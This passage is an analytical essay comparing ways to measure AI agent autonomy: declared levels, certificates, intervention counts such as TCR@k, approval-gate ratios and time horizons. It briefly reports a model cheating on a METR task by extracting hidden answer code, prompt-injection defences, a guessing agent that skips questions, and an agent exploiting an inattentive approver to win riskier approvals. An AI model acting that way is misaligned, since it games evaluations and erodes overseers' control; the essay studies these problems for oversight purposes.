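They illustrate the levels with one agent, with the same model, tools and computer throughout. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At Level 3 it plans the research and asks which topics to explore further. At Level 4 it makes those choices itself and asks only for things like a password or approval of the report's format. At Level 5 it simply delivers the report. The model is no more capable at Level 5 than at Level 1, but the developer lets it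 do more alone.

Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if its tasks are simple. Autonomy also doesn't depend on the range of actions an agent can take, since an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision.

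As with cars, users can learn from a declared level what their job is before they start. Someone who has to approve payments must be available while the agent works and know enough to spot a bad one. Someone with a Level 5 agent has to watch the logs and decide when to switch the agent off. An intervention rate can't be used to set these duties in advance, because it can't be measured until people have used the agent. A new model or tool can also make last month's rate obsolete.

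Levels can also set limits. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. A government body, a non-profit or a company could issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would run its own tests. A developer who gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database, would have to renew the certificate, because the agent might now meet more situations that need approval.

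However, a level alone is a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a Level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do so, which are about equally risky. The level also doesn't show how carefully people perform their role. A user assigned to approve an agent's actions is effectively an observer if they approve everything without reading it.

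### Adding help until the agent succeeds

To check a declared level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help the agent with a set of benchmark tasks:

1. The agent tries the tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at Level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user gives the kind of help typical of Level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions.
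3. If that isn't enough, the user adds the advice typical of Level 3, and so on down the levels.
4. Evaluators use the log of the user's involvement in the successful round to assign a level.

The standby user can be a person or another AI agent. Reaching Level 1 would take five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level evaluators expect the agent to have. They outline the procedure but do not report testing it.

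The result would depend on the threshold. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks alone and 85% with approvals would be rated Level 5 if the threshold is 50%, but Level 4 if it is 80%. The test also mixes up design and capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep apart. One agent may fail the solo round because it isn't good enough, and another because its developer makes it wait for an approval that never comes. Both could be rated Level 4, and an evaluator would need the logs to tell why each one failed.

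The assisted evaluation finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, whereas a certificate limits what the agent may do without help. To enforce that limit, a certifier would also need to test for cases where the agent acted when it should have waited.

### Completion within a budget of interventions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, count interventions directly. Their two measures are:

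- TCR@*k*, the task completion rate with at most *k* interventions per task;
- intervention load, the total number of interventions on all the tasks that the agent completes.

If *vᵢ* is the number of interventions on task *i*, and there are *n* tasks, then

TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *vᵢ* ≤ *k*) / *n*

and the load is the sum of *vᵢ* over the completed tasks.

Suppose an agent gets ten tasks. It completes eight, with 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 interventions, and fails the other two however much help it gets.

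| Interventions allowed per task (*k*) | Tasks completed | TCR@*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30% |
| 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 7 | 70% |
| 5 or more | 8 | 80% |

The load is 12, or 1.5 interventions per completed task. The table is more informative than this average because it shows that three tasks needed no help and that no amount of help would raise completion above 80%.

The load can also improve when the agent gets worse. If the agent could no longer complete the task that needed five interventions, its load would fall from 12 to 7. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because most of the failing agents in their experiments kept repeating blocked actions, and they expect a real user would have noticed and given up. That is reasonable in an experiment without users, but someone in an office may spend an hour helping with a task before abandoning it, and the load would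 omit that hour.

Their study is about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page for an agent to read. Many agents guard against it by asking a person to approve every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues instead label data as trusted or untrusted, and the system asks for approval only when an action doesn't comply with a security rule. They compared four designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. The results with OpenAI's o3-mini model were:

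| Design | TCR@0 | Intervention load |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, with approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent, with approval only when a rule requires it | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, which can also hide untrusted data from the model that plans | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | 59.1% | about 17 |

All four designs use the same old model, so the model can't explain the differences between them. The basic agent completed the same share of tasks under both approval rules, but its intervention load fell by a third when the rule changed. An intervention count therefore measures an agent together with the rules it works under, and a developer can lower the count by changing either.

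No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed a person would have granted it. Their count measures how often a design requires approval, but not how people respond. Real users also refuse, interrupt and change their minds. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent requests can lead people to approve without thinking.

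An agent can have a load of zero and still leave tasks unfinished. On a second benchmark, WASP, Prudentia needed no interventions but completed only 50% to 85% of the tasks, depending on the model and the website.

### Compulsory approvals per decision

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose a narrower count for agents that do chemistry:

*R* = *N*(gate) / *N*(decision)

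*N*(gate) is the number of mandatory human gates, which are interventions the ordinary workflow can't continue without. *N*(decision) is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. A required check counts as a gate. For example, AutoLabs writes and corrects laboratory protocols, but a person has to verify each one before the instruments run it. Monitoring, later inspection, emergency stops and setting the initial constraints don't count as gates.

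Li and colleagues would report the ratio of gates to decisions alongside a level. In their scheme, an agent reaches Level 3 only if it can carry out a physical experiment and respond to the results without a mandatory gate. They put AutoLabs at Level 2 because of its verification step. An agent with one gate in 40 decisions and another with 20 could both miss Level 3, but their ratios would be 2.5% and 50%.

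The ratio is less sensitive to users' habits than a count of all interventions, because nervous users can't add gates. In a fixed workflow, a developer could calculate it before anyone uses the agent. But it leaves out voluntary help, so it stays the same even if a chemist interrupts every ten minutes to correct the agent's reasoning. It is therefore closer to a more precise declared level than to a measure of realised autonomy. It also depends on what counts as one decision, since the same experiment could count as 40 decisions or 400. Li and colleagues don't calculate the ratio for any agent.

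### What an agent can do alone

Other measures need no interventions. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes about half the time, measured by how long it would take a human expert. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, more than double the figure for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the agent was already close to the limit of METR's tasks. Few of them are very long, and METR more often had to guess how long those would take a person.

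Cheating by newer models adds another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. An agent that does this needs no intervention, so someone has to check its unaided successes too. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

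The time horizon is closely related to TCR@*k*. METR allows no interventions and varies the length of the task, while Kolluri and colleagues keep the tasks the same and vary the number of interventions. An evaluator could vary both and find, for example, the length of task that an agent completes half the time with one answered question. At present, an agent that would finish after one short answer is marked as failing, just like an agent that cannot start the task.

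OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks are roughly TCR@0 for real work. Even in October, its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, so their 50% time horizon for this work would probably be under four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's data, that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research because real work is messier. He may be right, but part of the gap could come from researchers stepping in. A researcher who steps in after ten minutes prevents the agent from finishing alone, even if it would have succeeded, while nobody steps in during METR's tests.

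Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object to human time as a yardstick because it depends on how good the human is. They measure a task's complexity by counting its smallest meaningful steps. Several clicks in a presentation program, for instance, might form the single step of adjusting the title fonts. An agent's autonomy is then

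max {*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}

where *k* here is the complexity of a task, SR(*k*) is the agent's success rate at that complexity, and *H* is the success rate that the user requires. If an agent falls short of, say, 80% on a whole task, the user can split the task into simpler parts that the agent handles more reliably.

To check the scale, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels of complexity. The model ranked the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, so the order is doubtful in about one in six. There is also little evidence outside a few fields. Management and law together make up less than 2% of the benchmark examples they studied, although much of the work in both fields is digital.

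A third approach, which Cihon and others proposed in 2025, is to inspect the code that runs an agent. The code might show, for example, that every command to delete a file has to pass through an approval step. Inspection takes few resources and is safe, because nobody has to run the agent. Feng and colleagues accept it as a preliminary check but object that it doesn't capture how users and agents interact. The code can't show whether people read what they approve.

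### Large tasks and small ones

Tasks have the same weakness as sessions, because users can divide up their work as they like. One person might ask an agent to rebuild a website and step in four times. Another might give it the same work as four separate tasks and step in once during each. The agent needed the same help in both cases, but the rate is four interventions per task for the first user and one for the second.

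Lassiter and Bent also list a rate per step, which removes this problem but creates another. An agent that takes 200 small steps to do what another does in 50 would have a quarter of the other's intervention rate for the same amount of help. Wang and colleagues avoid raw counts of actions for a similar reason.

A fairer comparison would give both agents the same tasks and report TCR@*k* separately for short, medium and long ones. But a fixed set of tasks measures how an agent does in a test, so a company that wants to know how much help its staff give the agent still has to count interventions in its own work. It can sort them by task length.

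### Ten approvals or one takeover

Suppose two agents each prepare a company's monthly accounts. Agent A asks the bookkeeper to approve ten entries, and the bookkeeper agrees each time. Agent B asks nothing, but the bookkeeper takes over halfway through and redoes a third of the work.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10 approvals | 1 takeover |
| Completed with at most one intervention? | No | Yes |
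| User's role in Feng and colleagues' scheme | Approver (Level 4) | Collaborator (Level 2) |

Agent B looks more autonomous than agent A by intervention count. The declared levels rank them the other way, which is more convincing here because agent A did all the work and agent B didn't.

Combining approvals can also distort the count. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing a to-do list of ten items, each of which would normally need its own approval. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the whole email, then carry out all ten, which reduces the number of interventions from ten to one. The user has still authorised ten actions, but has to spot a harmful item before endorsing the email rather than when the agent is about to act on it.

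Weighting interventions by the time they take, as the attention measures for robots do, would correct the comparison between agents A and B. But it would give very little weight to a large bank transfer that someone approves in two seconds. Publishing separate counts for approvals, answers, corrections and takeovers would be more useful, and the roles in Feng and colleagues' levels suggest those categories.

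### Questions that an agent doesn't ask

An agent can also avoid interventions by guessing. Suppose two agents each pay 100 invoices, 20 of which are ambiguous because two suppliers have the same name. One agent asks about all 20, while the other never asks and picks the right supplier half the time.

| | Careful agent | Guessing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 20 | 0 |
| Correct payments | 100 | 90 |
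| TCR@0 | 80% | 90% |
| TCR@1 | 100% | 90% |

A buyer who looked only at interventions, or only at TCR@0, would choose the guessing agent and get ten wrong payments. TCR@1 ranks the careful agent higher. But even TCR@1 is accurate only if someone checks every payment. In ordinary use, a wrong payment might count as a completed task until a supplier complained.

Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. For security, Kolluri and colleagues use fixed rules instead of the model to determine when the system must ask for approval, so the model can't skip a required approval, even if an attacker tries to persuade it to. The rules don't detect when an agent has misunderstood its task, though, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can replace human approval only for security.

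If customers chose agents by their intervention rates, developers would have a reason to make agents ask for input less often. California's disengagement count created a similar incentive for car companies. Developers could train an agent to guess, put five questions in one message so that they count as a single intervention, or make automatic approval the default. Some of these changes would still be improvements, since most people would rather answer five questions at once than be interrupted five times.

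Evaluators could test for suppression by planting ambiguities in some tasks and recording how often an agent asks questions on those tasks and on clear ones. The careful agent would ask on every ambiguous task and no clear ones, while the guessing agent would never ask. A developer who trained an agent to ask less would then have to show that the agent had dropped only its unnecessary questions.

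Developers can also game a declared level, for example by claiming Level 4 for an agent whose approval requests are so frequent or vague that nobody reads them. Feng and colleagues also worry that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit an inattentive approver to get gradually riskier actions approved. The agent's declared level and intervention rate could both stay the same while the user lost control.

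### Where a rate can stand in for a level

An intervention rate can't set the rules for an agent before anyone uses it, as a declared level can. A bank that wants a person to approve every large transfer has to decide that in advance. It may also want to keep the rule after 10,000 correct transfers, because someone has to be accountable for the money. A low rate of corrections might persuade the bank to relax the rule, but the bank would still have to state the new one.

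An intervention rate is better suited to checking a declared level than to replacing it. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a Level 4 agent contacts its user only about blockers and approvals. If users rewrite the agent's plan in half of its tasks, it is working at Level 2 or 3. The check can also reveal more autonomy than the declared level allows. If an agent with a Level 3 certificate buys things without consulting anyone, its intervention rate will be low because it is breaking the terms of its certificate.

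Li and colleagues suggest something closer to a replacement, which is to work out the level from records of what the agent did. Within a given domain, such as one type of experiment with specified instruments, the agent's level would be

*L* = max {*ℓ* : Pr(level in a run ≥ *ℓ*) ≥ *ρ*}

This is the highest level *ℓ* that the agent reaches in at least a share *ρ* of its runs. Suppose an agent completes an experiment at Level 3 in 85 of 100 runs. It would be a Level 3 agent if *ρ* were 80%, but not if *ρ* were 90%. Even 100 runs might be too few to tell whether it meets either threshold, since the 95% interval for the true share is about 76% to 91%. But the level would at least be based on evidence, and people could still use it to decide who is responsible for what. For AI agents, this seems a better replacement for the declared level than a count of interventions alone.

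The count would still help in planning how much human work the agents need. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, gives an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16.

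That is about 46 hours of agent work a day for each researcher. If the agents needed someone once an hour, a researcher would have to intervene about every ten minutes of an eight-hour day. If they needed someone once every four hours, the researcher would have to intervene about 11 times a day. The agents could be at Level 4 in both cases, so a manager deciding how many agents one person can supervise would need to know the intervention rate.
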